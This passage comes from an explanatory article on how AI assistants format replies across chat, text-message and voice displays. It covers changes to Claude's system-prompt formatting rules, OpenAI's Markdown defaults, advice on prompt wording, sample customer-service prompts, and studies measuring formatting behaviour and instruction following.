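The April prompt also told Claude to leave out formatting when the person explicitly asked. It no longer singled out emotional or advice-driven conversations, and called for prose in "typical conversations" and in answers to simple questions. Dropping the mention of advice seems reasonable, because voters on the French arena favored bold text most on requests for advice.

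The June prompt for Fable 5 kept most of this in fewer words. Anthropic allowed lists only when the person asked for them or when the content was so multifaceted that lists were "essential for clarity". This doesn't fit very well with the prompt's rule for reports, which requires prose unless the person asks for a list or ranking. A technical report comparing six products, for example, is multifaceted enough to need a list or table.

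### Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German edition of the page for the next prompt, is dated 1 September 2026. A few days later, the blogger Breunig put the old and new list rules side by side in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026).

Lists no longer have to be essential, but they do have to "help with clarity". The rule requiring prose in reports and explanations is gone, as are the rule about simple questions and the minimum length for a bullet. Claude should still use the minimum formatting needed for clarity and avoid bullets in a refusal.

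The new rule is stricter for personal conversation, excluding all formatting from friendly, personal or emotional chats. It also gives a reason, which is that formatting makes these chats more formal and professional than they should be.

Breunig's text comes from a GitHub collection of leaked prompts, but two pieces of evidence support its wording. Willison, who worked from Anthropic's own pages, quotes the same new line telling Claude to avoid words such as "genuinely" and "honestly". Anthropic also recommends a formatting rule to developers using Fable 5.1 that is nearly the same as the one in the leaked prompt, including lists that "help with clarity" and plain prose for emotional exchanges.

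Seen next to the earlier prompts, some of the September changes are returns to older rules:

| | Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 (autumn 2025) | Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | Fable 5 (June 2026) | Fable 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports and explanations** | Prose | Prose | Prose | No separate rule |
| **Emotional conversation** | No lists | Not named | Not named | No formatting |
| **Refusals** | Not mentioned | No bullets | No bullets | No bullets |
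| **When a list is justified** | When asked | When asked or essential | When asked or essential | When asked or helpful |
| **User asks for no formatting** | Not mentioned | Always comply | Not mentioned | Always comply |

Anthropic writes a separate prompt for each model, and the models differ in size and behaviour, so the table doesn't show the history of a single model. Still, the rule about emotional conversation dates back to 2025, and the promise to honour requests for no formatting was already in the April prompt.

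Under the Fable 5 rules, "How do I descale a kettle?" is a simple question and calls for prose, even though numbered steps would be easier to follow while handling the kettle. The looser test lets Fable 5.1 use numbered steps. But the old rules also rightly required prose for an explanation of why limescale forms. Under the new rules, Claude has to recognize for itself that a list wouldn't make that explanation clearer.

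### Guesses about why the rules changed

Anthropic doesn't explain the change to the app's prompt in either the prompt or the guides. Breunig's theory is that the old ban on bullets had made Claude's prose worse. He says Fable 5 and Opus 5 pack curt points into dense paragraphs, like bulleted lists without the bullets, and he partly blames a prompt that discouraged bullets without giving a reason.

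This is plausible, since a model can easily obey a rule against bullets by deleting the hyphens. But some of the cramped writing must come from the model itself. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, warns that in long sessions the model can fall into dense shorthand with chains of arrows, and developers who use the API don't have the app's ban on bullets in their prompts.

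The Fable 5.1 guide suggests another explanation. In it, Anthropic says that earlier models used too many bullets and too much bold in chat, and that many developers wrote rules to limit them. Fable 5.1 has the opposite tendency, with less bold and fewer headings and lists, so Anthropic advises removing those rules or replacing them with ones that describe when formatting is appropriate. If the model already formats lightly, the app's prompt also needs fewer instructions to limit formatting. The guide doesn't discuss the app's prompt in this context, so this is also a guess, but it needs fewer assumptions than Breunig's.

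Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the general guide for current models, lists formatting as a change in Fable 5.1 but not in 5.2, so developers can probably keep the same formatting rules when they upgrade. The guide doesn't show the Claude app's current prompt for Fable 5.2, and the September wording can't be assumed to be that prompt.

### OpenAI's defaults in the API

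OpenAI has handled unknown displays mainly by changing what its models do when the developer gives no instruction.

Starting with the December 2024 version of o1, OpenAI's reasoning models avoided Markdown in the API. According to OpenAI's documentation, developers could turn it back on by putting "Formatting re-enabled" on the first line of the developer message, OpenAI's name for the developer's system prompt. The phrase allows formatting but gives the model no information about the app or its users, such as that the app can't show tables or that most users ask one-line questions.

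An extra line in the prompt might have helped o3 and o4-mini, which ranked low on Scale AI's arena, but the line was easy to miss.

OpenAI kept the plain-text default for GPT-5, contrary to its Model Spec. Its prompting guide for GPT-5 said that developers could usually get Markdown by asking for it, and suggested telling the model to use it only "where semantically correct". That means code formatting for code, lists for items that form a list, and tables for tabular information. This instruction is better than just asking for Markdown, which a model could satisfy by bolding the first words of every paragraph.

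The same guide warned that a model sometimes stops following a Markdown instruction as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI got consistent results by repeating the instruction every three to five user messages.

Claude's apps use a similar remedy. In its 2025 prompts, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude may forget its instructions in long conversations and that a reminder might appear at the end of the user's message. For developers, Anthropic is testing system messages that disappear from the model's view at the next user message. The Fable 5.1 guide uses them for other kinds of reminders, but they would suit formatting too, because old copies wouldn't pile up in the conversation. If a user switched from typing to speaking halfway through, the developer could also use one to tell the model about the switch without rewriting the original prompt. Anthropic warns that rewriting the prompt makes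 the model's earlier reasoning unusable and throws away saved processing.

OpenAI's newest models have moved away from plain text, and GPT-6 Astra tends towards lists and tables. A prompt that never mentioned formatting could therefore have produced plain text with GPT-5 and stray asterisks after an upgrade. A prompt that firmly requested Markdown, because GPT-5 needed it, could now produce too much. Claude has changed in the other direction, and Anthropic warns that a long block of rules against Markdown, written for older models, can make Fable 5.1 leave out structure that the content needs. A prompt that states how the output will be displayed is safer than one that corrects a particular model's habits.

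### Anthropic's advice on wording

Anthropic has given developers much the same formatting advice since 2025, when it appeared in Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices*.

Anthropic's first recommendation is to tell the model what to write instead of what to avoid. It suggests asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" instead of saying "Do not use markdown in your response". A model could obey a ban on Markdown by removing the hyphens from the four bullets about limescale and putting each sentence on its own line, but the causal links would still be missing. A request for connected paragraphs rules that out.

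Anthropic doesn't follow this advice strictly in its own examples. Its longest sample prompt calls for clear, flowing prose but also contains "DO NOT use ordered lists" and "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points". A prohibition is sometimes the shortest way to be precise, and it probably does little harm when the prompt also describes the format the developer wants.

Anthropic's sample prompt for mathematics without LaTeX is a good mixture of the two. It asks for plain text, names the notation to avoid, and gives replacements, such as "/" for division and "*" for multiplication. The asterisk is fine in a plain text field, but in a window that renders Markdown and not LaTeX it could disappear, as it did from the box measuring `20*15*10` cm. A developer with that kind of display should ask for "×" or the word "times" instead.

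The second recommendation is to give the reason for an instruction. For example, Anthropic advises developers who don't want ellipses to explain that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and won't be able to pronounce them, rather than writing only "NEVER use ellipses". From the reason, the model can infer that it should also avoid asterisks, web addresses and tables, which the developer may not have thought to list.

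Developers can also write the prompt in the format they want for the reply. According to Anthropic, a prompt's formatting might influence the reply's, and removing Markdown from the prompt can reduce the amount in the reply. But developers often write system prompts as Markdown documents, with headings and bullets, because these are easy to edit, and then add a line near the bottom asking for plain prose.

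Anthropic also suggests having the model put its prose inside a named tag. This can work, but the application then has to remove the tag, or the reader will see the tag instead of markdown asterisks.

Developers can also include sample replies in the prompt, which Anthropic calls one of the most reliable ways to control format. It recommends varying them so that the model doesn't pick up an accidental pattern. If every sample reply in a phone prompt has three sentences, the model may answer everything in three sentences.

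The guides include no measurements of how this advice affects formatting, such as how much less Markdown a model writes when the developer removes Markdown from the prompt. Still, Anthropic has seen far more prompts than any outside developer, which is a reason to start with its suggestions.

### Shorter prompts that describe the setting

In 2026, Anthropic began advising developers to write shorter prompts. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports on a talk by Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff. Shihipar said that early models needed short prompts with many examples and restrictions, that prompts grew as models understood more, and that the Fable 5 generation works better with shorter prompts again. Anthropic now tries to steer these models with context instead of hard rules.

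In its guide to Fable 5, Anthropic likewise writes that one brief instruction can control most behaviour as effectively as a list of every unwanted pattern. Anthropic adds that instructions saved from use with older models are often too prescriptive and can make the results worse. Breunig relays the example of a reviewer whose instructions for making slide presentations gave terrible results with Fable until he deleted a good part of them.

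The list rules in Claude's app became shorter too, from about 265 words for Opus 4.7 to 160 for Fable 5 and 115 for Fable 5.1. About a quarter of the September version explains why formatting doesn't suit a personal chat. Other parts of the prompt grew, however. Willison found a long new section against reproducing song lyrics, which Anthropic added within days of news that music publishers were suing it. Companies seem to shorten the rules where they trust the model's judgement and lengthen them where a mistake could be expensive.

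Some evidence suggests that describing the situation can account for most of a prompt's effect, though none of it is about formatting. The Fable 5.1 guide offers several paragraphs of instructions that stop the model from pausing to ask permission during long tasks. Anthropic says most of the effect comes from the opening, which tells the model that the user isn't watching in real time.

Willison's *359 posts tagged “anthropic”* quotes figures for a similar case from Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2. On small coding tasks, the model merged duplicated code in under 10% of runs. This rose to about 75% when an added sentence in the prompt described the model as the code's owner and maintainer, without mentioning duplicates. A sentence such as "your replies go out as text messages" might similarly affect length, headings and tables together, but this would need testing.

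Shihipar also says that examples tend to constrain the newer models, because the models are more imaginative than the examples. This is a drawback when a programmer wants a fresh solution, but it may help with formatting, particularly when the display accepts only one syntax for bold.

### Three sample prompts

The example prompts below apply this advice to a kettle maker that answers customers in three places. The prompts themselves contain no Markdown. They are untested, so a developer should try them on real questions before deploying them, and again after changing models.

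For a web chat:

```text
You help customers on a kettle maker's website. The chat window renders
Markdown, including tables, but not LaTeX. Use numbered steps for procedures
and a table for comparing several kettles. Write explanations in paragraphs
that make clear how one thing leads to another. When someone is upset or just
chatting, answer in a few plain sentences.
```

The first sentence describes the model's role and its readers. The second describes the display, which the model cannot detect. It mentions LaTeX because Claude's latest models use it for mathematics by default, and the formula for limescale would otherwise appear as raw notation.

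The two kinds of content in the third sentence gain most from structure. The word "several" is there because a price difference between just two kettles fits in a sentence. The fourth sentence is a request for connected explanations, which is more useful than forbidding bullets. The last sentence is for cases where a heading would be unwelcome, such as a reply to a customer who has just flooded the kitchen. With one of OpenAI's older reasoning models, the developer would also need to put "Formatting re-enabled" on the first line.

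For an SMS service:

```text
You answer kettle owners' questions by text message. Their phones show every
character you type, and longer replies cost us more. Write plain sentences,
under 160 characters if that covers what the person needs and under 300 if it
doesn't. Use straight quotation marks and no emoji or backticks, which raise
the cost. Never cut a safety warning to save space.
```

The second sentence gives the reasons for everything that follows. Telling the model that the phone shows every character lets it avoid asterisks, number signs and table bars without a separate rule for each. The two limits keep a reply to one or two texts.

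The rule about quotation marks, emoji and backticks is there because the model is unlikely to work out which characters switch a message to the more expensive encoding. The application should still replace those characters and count the length, since a program does both more reliably than a model. The final sentence protects the line about rinsing, which a model under pressure to be brief might drop. A reply could be:

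> Fill the kettle with half water, half white vinegar. Boil it, leave it 30 minutes, then empty it and wipe out the loose scale. Rinse twice before you use it.

This is 157 characters and fits in one text.

For a phone line:

```text
You answer a kettle maker's phone line. A speech engine reads your replies
aloud, so callers can't skim or reread them. Use short, ordinary sentences, and
write numbers and units as words. For a long procedure, give two or three
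steps, include any safety warning that applies so far, and ask whether the
caller is ready for more. If the answer is on a web page, offer to text the link.
```

The second sentence serves the same purpose as Anthropic's explanation about ellipses. It also adds that callers can't look back, which is a reason to be brief as well as to avoid symbols. If the company used a speech-to-speech model, the mention of a speech engine would be untrue, and the developer should instead write that callers hear the replies.

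A developer whose speech engine reads "500 ml" correctly can delete the clause about writing "five hundred millilitres" in full. The instruction about procedures follows the two-part spoken kettle answer, which gives the warning before the pause. The last sentence belongs in the prompt only if the system can send a text. Otherwise, callers will be told to expect a link that never arrives.

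## How well models follow formatting instructions and fit the setting

A developer who tries the kettle prompts on real questions could see three kinds of failure. The model might write faulty Markdown, such as a table without the required row of hyphens. It might ignore an instruction and put an emoji in a text message. Or it might follow every instruction but still misjudge the setting, such as by reading a string of part numbers to a caller, which the phone prompt doesn't forbid.

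The first two failures are easier to test for because a program or another model can check an answer for them without information about where it will appear.

### Writing Markdown without being asked

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MDEval*, tested how well nine models format answers when nobody mentions formatting. They assembled 20,000 questions in English and Chinese and removed those that would probably get a short answer that didn't need Markdown.

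MDEval scores an answer by comparing it with an edited copy of itself. GPT-4o rewrites the answer in structured Markdown, keeping the content the same where possible. A program converts both versions to HTML and throws away everything except the tags. It then counts the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one set of tags into the other:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer set of tags}}$$

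Suppose a model writes the kettle answer with its heading, numbered steps and final warning, but no bold. If only opening tags count, as one unit each, the answer has six units: a heading, a list, three list items and a paragraph. If GPT-4o's rewrite adds the four bold passages, it has ten. The edit distance is four, and the answer scores 0.6.

The version without bold loses 40% of the marks, even though it is valid Markdown and arguably better for having less emphasis. MDEval does detect faulty Markdown, since a bold phrase without its closing asterisks produces no tag, but it penalizes valid answers with less formatting in the same way. Because of the filtering, it also has few questions where the best answer would have no formatting.

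DeepSeek-V2 scored highest, at 0.946, followed by GPT-4o at 0.865. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.569, below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and Baichuan2-13B came last with 0.171. After training on 1,600 well-formatted answers, Baichuan2 reached 0.73, so its low score came more from its default style than from an inability to write Markdown. All nine models are long out of date.

To compare the scores with human judgement, Chen and colleagues showed people two anonymous answers to the same question and asked which they preferred. MDEval's scores matched their choices 84.1% of the time excluding ties and 63.4% including them. Most of that drop occurs because the method predicts a tie only if two scores are exactly equal, so it misses nearly all ties, which made up at least a fifth of the votes. A more serious problem is that MDEval's rewriting step improved agreement by less than a percentage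 point over a much simpler method. A formula that counts Markdown elements, with each repeat worth half as much as the one before, agreed with 83.4% of the votes excluding ties.

The people who voted saw rendered answers, although they could switch to the raw text. MDEval as a whole assumes a web chat that renders both Markdown and LaTeX. Chen and colleagues criticize Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing an equation in plain text where GPT-4o mini used LaTeX, but Claude's version would have been easier to read in a text message. A high MDEval score is a mild recommendation for using a model in a chat window, and it doesn't measure how well the model's formatting suits other displays.

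### Formatting habits differ between models

Models format so differently that a program can often tell them apart by their Markdown alone. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on thousands of answers from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to identify which model had written each one. With the full text, it was right 97.1% of the time. When they replaced all the words with "xxx" and left only bold, italics, headings, lists and code blocks, it was still right 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o tended to put a heading at the top and bold the key point of each numbered item, while Claude used plain lists, often without bold.

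Those models date from 2024. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide more recent figures for 18 mostly small models in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They removed formatting requests from 279 open-ended questions and collected at least 30 answers to each question from each model. The table shows how often, for two answers to the same question, one used a formatting feature and the other didn't.

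| Feature | Two answers from one model | Answers from two models |
|---|---|---|
| Headings | 8.0% | 40.4% |
| Bold or italics | 7.3% | 23.5% |
| Lists | 7.2% | 16.1% |

Each model is fairly consistent, and the models disagree most about headings. Among five families of open models, disagreement about lists fell by about 40% between 2024 and 2026. Disagreement about headings rose by 8%, which could be due to chance. The sizes of the models also changed over those years. The study included no Claude model and only the small GPT-5.4 Nano from OpenAI, so larger assistants may behave differently.

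Qiu and colleagues also followed two open models through their training. Many of the differences in format became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. Later stages, including preference training, widened the differences in how the models used headings but narrowed those in how densely they used lists. Preference training therefore doesn't affect every kind of formatting in the same way.

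This means a developer who changes models without changing the prompt should expect the headings to change, but it doesn't show which model formats best.

### Obeying an instruction about format

A model that never uses bullets will pass a test that forbids them, even if it ignores the instruction. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ReFormBench* by first having each model answer every question without formatting instructions. They count a requirement as a correction only if it conflicts with that first answer. For example, "no headings" is a correction for a model that gave the kettle answer a heading, and "add a table" is one for a model that didn't use a table.

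ReFormBench tests whether an instruction in a single message can override a model's habit. The model never sees its first answer again, so the benchmark doesn't measure its ability to revise a draft.

The benchmark has 910 questions and 5,000 instructions, each combining three requirements. These cover 66 features, from tables and nested lists to sign-offs. The same question appears with different combinations, which lets Gao and colleagues check whether a correction is stable. Suppose a model's default is the kettle answer, and it gets these three instructions:

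1. No bold, no heading, and use numbered steps.
2. No bold, no heading, and no table.
3. No bold, no table, and use numbered steps.

It follows all of them, except that it leaves the heading in its second answer. It has then obeyed two of the three instructions completely. For stability, a correction must succeed every time it comes up. "No bold" passes, since it worked three times out of three. "No heading" fails because it worked only once out of twice, and the pair "no bold and no heading" fails with it. The overall stability score is the average of the success rates for single corrections, pairs and sets of three:

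$$\text{stability} = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + R_3}{3}$$

Here are six of the ten models, with all figures in percent:

| Model | Instructions fully obeyed | Stability | Single corrections | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 82.8 | 64.7 | 80.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0 | 62.3 | 78.6 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 60.6 | 78.3 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.4 | 44.8 | 65.8 | 24.7 |
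| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 42.3 | 63.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.8 | 40.1 | 62.0 | 20.6 |

The scores in the last column are low partly because a set of three corrections covers about nine instructions on average, and a model fails the set if it gets any of them wrong. If errors were independent, a model that got each instruction right 93% of the time would still fail about half the sets. Gao and colleagues also discarded the instructions that were easiest for the ten models, so all of these scores are lower than they would be for ordinary requests.

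Many of the requirements are fussier than a developer is likely to need. In one example, the model has to explain an invoice discrepancy under exactly two headings, with one numbered line under each, one phrase in double quotation marks and one note in brackets. GPT-5.6 Sol got everything right except that it used brackets twice. One of the two models judging the answers missed the second pair.

The judges disagreed on about 12% of all requirements. The researchers reviewed roughly a third of those cases by hand but did not check the cases where the judges agreed, so mistakes that both made are still in the scores.

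In a separate experiment, Qwen3.6-27B's default habits had only a small effect on whether it followed instructions. Given one requirement at a time, it met 86.8% of those that went against its default and 91.3% of those that matched it. Combining requirements had a similarly small effect. The model met all three in a single answer 64% of the time, compared with about 70% if it had answered each separately. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, adding a short prompt instruction to list the requirements and check the answer against them raised the share of fully obeyed instructions from 53% to 65%.

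Gao and colleagues put every instruction in a user message, used no system prompt, and ended each test after one answer, so their results can't show whether a model still follows a developer's instruction after twenty messages. OpenAI has warned that models can follow Markdown instructions less reliably in conversations that long. Gao and colleagues also didn't check whether the content got worse when the format improved.

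### What is left when Markdown is forbidden

A plain ban on Markdown is much easier to obey than ReFormBench's combinations. Freeburg asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays, first with no instruction about format and then with an instruction to write only flowing prose, without headings, bullets, bold or lists. Under the ban, eleven models used no Markdown, while Claude Haiku 3.5 still used about one feature per 1,000 words. Essays are an easy case because people normally write them in prose, and two of the models used no Markdown even without the ban.

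The ban often left other habits in place. Sun and colleagues gave four small models a similar instruction to write plain text, and a classifier could still tell their answers apart 91.4% of the time, down from 96.3%. Freeburg measured use of the em dash, a long dash that many readers take as a sign of AI writing. With the ban, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 10.6 to 9.1 per 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 9.1 to 0.2. Meta's two Llama models never used any.

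Freeburg attributes models' use of em dashes to Markdown "leaking into prose". On this account, models learn from Markdown to mark the boundaries between ideas, often with some kind of dash. When they are told not to use headings and bullets, they keep using em dashes because these are also ordinary punctuation. The em dash has no function in Markdown, so the claim is about a general habit of structuring text, not leftover symbols.

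If the explanation is right, models that use more Markdown by default should also use more em dashes. The published figures for Freeburg's twelve models show a moderate correlation of about 0.57, but with large exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 used very little Markdown and almost as many em dashes as GPT-4.1, while GPT-4o mini used nearly as much Markdown as GPT-4.1 and fewer than half as many em dashes. With twelve models from only five companies, a correlation of this size could easily come from other differences in how the companies train their models.

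Banning Markdown is a poor test of the explanation, because either result can fit. GPT-4.1 kept its em dashes, which Freeburg interprets as the habit surviving. Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly all of them when told to avoid Markdown. This could be evidence that em dashes and Markdown are linked, or that Claude responded to "flowing prose" by changing its style. Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to falsify, since it explains a high rate by Markdown plus later training and a low rate by later training that suppressed the habit.

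The version of Llama 3.1 8B without assistant training is more informative, and its output gives the theory little support. It wrote plenty of Markdown but only four em dashes in 8,186 words. This rate, about 0.5 per 1,000 words, is near the bottom of the range Freeburg found in eight published essays by people (0.3 to 17.1). Rival explanations include the heavy use of dashes in nineteenth-century books and human raters' preference for prose that sounds educated, and Freeburg's data can't rule out either.

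The leftover dashes can matter to a developer. The 157-character text message about the kettle fits in one segment, but a single em dash would force an encoding that holds fewer characters per segment, and the message would then need three. When Freeburg added an explicit ban on em dashes to the instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped using them completely, while GPT-4.1's rate fell from 8.2 to 3.9 per 1,000 words. A program that replaces the dash before sending is more dependable than an instruction.

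### Choosing a format from the setting

Testing whether a model formats well is harder when the prompt describes only the setting. A clean test would use the same question and model and change only the sentence describing where the answer will appear. Several recent studies come close to this but also change other things.

*Not the Same Protector* (2026) compared four chatbots' answers in their own voice and text interfaces. Claude's typical voice answer was about a third as long as its text answer, while Gemini's and Grok's were about a ninth as long. GPT's voice and text answers were almost the same length, at 113 and 118 words. The products differ a lot in how they handle speech, but a voice interface may have its own model, hidden instructions and length limit, so the differences can't be attributed to the models detecting that someone is listening.

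The same problem affects comparisons of chat windows with the API. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that even when the two gave the same answer to a test question, they worded it differently, and sometimes only one added an explanation. The chat window's hidden instructions could account for both differences.

*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) varied what the system prompt said about the reader, not the display. When the prompt described a neurodivergent user, two models used more headings and divided tasks into finer steps. This is some evidence that models change their formatting in response to a description, but it doesn't show whether they would respond as well to "your replies go out as text messages", or whether readers would have found the extra headings helpful. EVA-Bench judges whether an agent's spoken turns are easy to take in,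 but it tests only speaking agents, so it can't show whether the same model would write differently for a screen.

### OpenAI's test of its own rules

OpenAI's Model Spec called for judgement about format as well as for Markdown, so a test of how well models follow the spec might fill this gap. Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe such a test in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, with 596 prompts that cover 225 specific points in the spec. Each prompt is a short conversation with a note on what counts as compliance. In one, a developer has set up a bot that only ever replies with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from, so the model passes only if it writes one.

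GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer counts as compliant if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 84% and 87%. GPT-5 Thinking was grading its own answers, which may have raised its score. OpenAI had also changed the spec since it trained the older models, so Guo and Wolfe expected some of the improvement.

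These figures are very weak evidence about formatting. The prompts cover every section of the spec that deals with text-only conversations, so at least one probably touches on the Markdown default. But there are fewer than three prompts per point on average, which is too few to measure what a model usually does. Guo and Wolfe also report results only for whole sections of the spec, so an unnecessary table would be counted together with other style faults. A model could score 89% overall and still get every formatting prompt wrong. The haiku example tests whether a model follows an explicit instruction, which is a different skill from inferring a format.

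The scores also don't apply to voice, since Guo and Wolfe tested only text, or to the current rules, which OpenAI revised in October.

*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, tested 16 models against guidelines published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found consistent gaps between the guidelines and the models' behaviour. The audit covers behaviour in general, so these gaps don't necessarily involve formatting.

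### A test that changes only the setting

A direct test would not need much equipment. The experimenter could take 40 questions, ten each of procedures, comparisons, explanations and personal messages, and give them to one model with three system prompts that differ in a single sentence:

- Your replies appear in a web chat window.
- Your replies go out as text messages.
- A speech engine reads your replies aloud over the phone.

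None of these mentions formatting, so the model has to infer what would suit the display.

The experimenter would then show every answer on all three surfaces, including the two it wasn't written for. Some people would read it in a chat window that renders Markdown, others would get it as a text message, and others would hear it. They wouldn't know which prompt had produced it, and nobody would get the same question twice. Where possible, the experimenter should score each answer by what people can do afterwards. The experimenter could ask people to put the steps from the kettle answer in order, including the rinsing, or to say why a jug of the same water in the fridge stays clear after they get the explanation of limescale. Personal messages have no task to complete, so people would have to rate those replies.

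With invented scores out of 100, the results might look like this:

| Answer written for | In a chat window | As a text message | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Text message | 65 | 75 | 65 |
| Phone | 65 | 65 | 75 |

The model's gain on a surface is the score there of the answers written for that surface, minus the average score there of the answers written for the other two surfaces. In this example the gain is 15 points in the chat window, 17.5 by text message and 22.5 on the phone. A model that ignored the description would write much the same answer each time, and its gains would be close to zero. A model that just wrote something short and plain everywhere outside the chat window would have nearly identical second and third rows.

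Each answer would need about nine judges on each surface, the number with which Broukhim and colleagues got reasonably stable averages. Forty questions, three versions and three surfaces make 360 combinations, or 3,240 judgements at nine each. Compar:IA has collected far more votes than that, but the experimenter should also have the model answer each question several times, which would multiply the number of judgements needed.

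Two more rows would make the results more useful to developers. The first would contain answers from a prompt that specifies the format, such as "write plain sentences with no Markdown". If those did well as text messages and the answers from the bare description didn't, the model could write in the right format but had failed to infer it from the description. The second would contain the chat-window answers after a converter had removed or translated the markup. If people did just as well with those, the application could handle the display, and the developer wouldn't need to mention text messages in the prompt.
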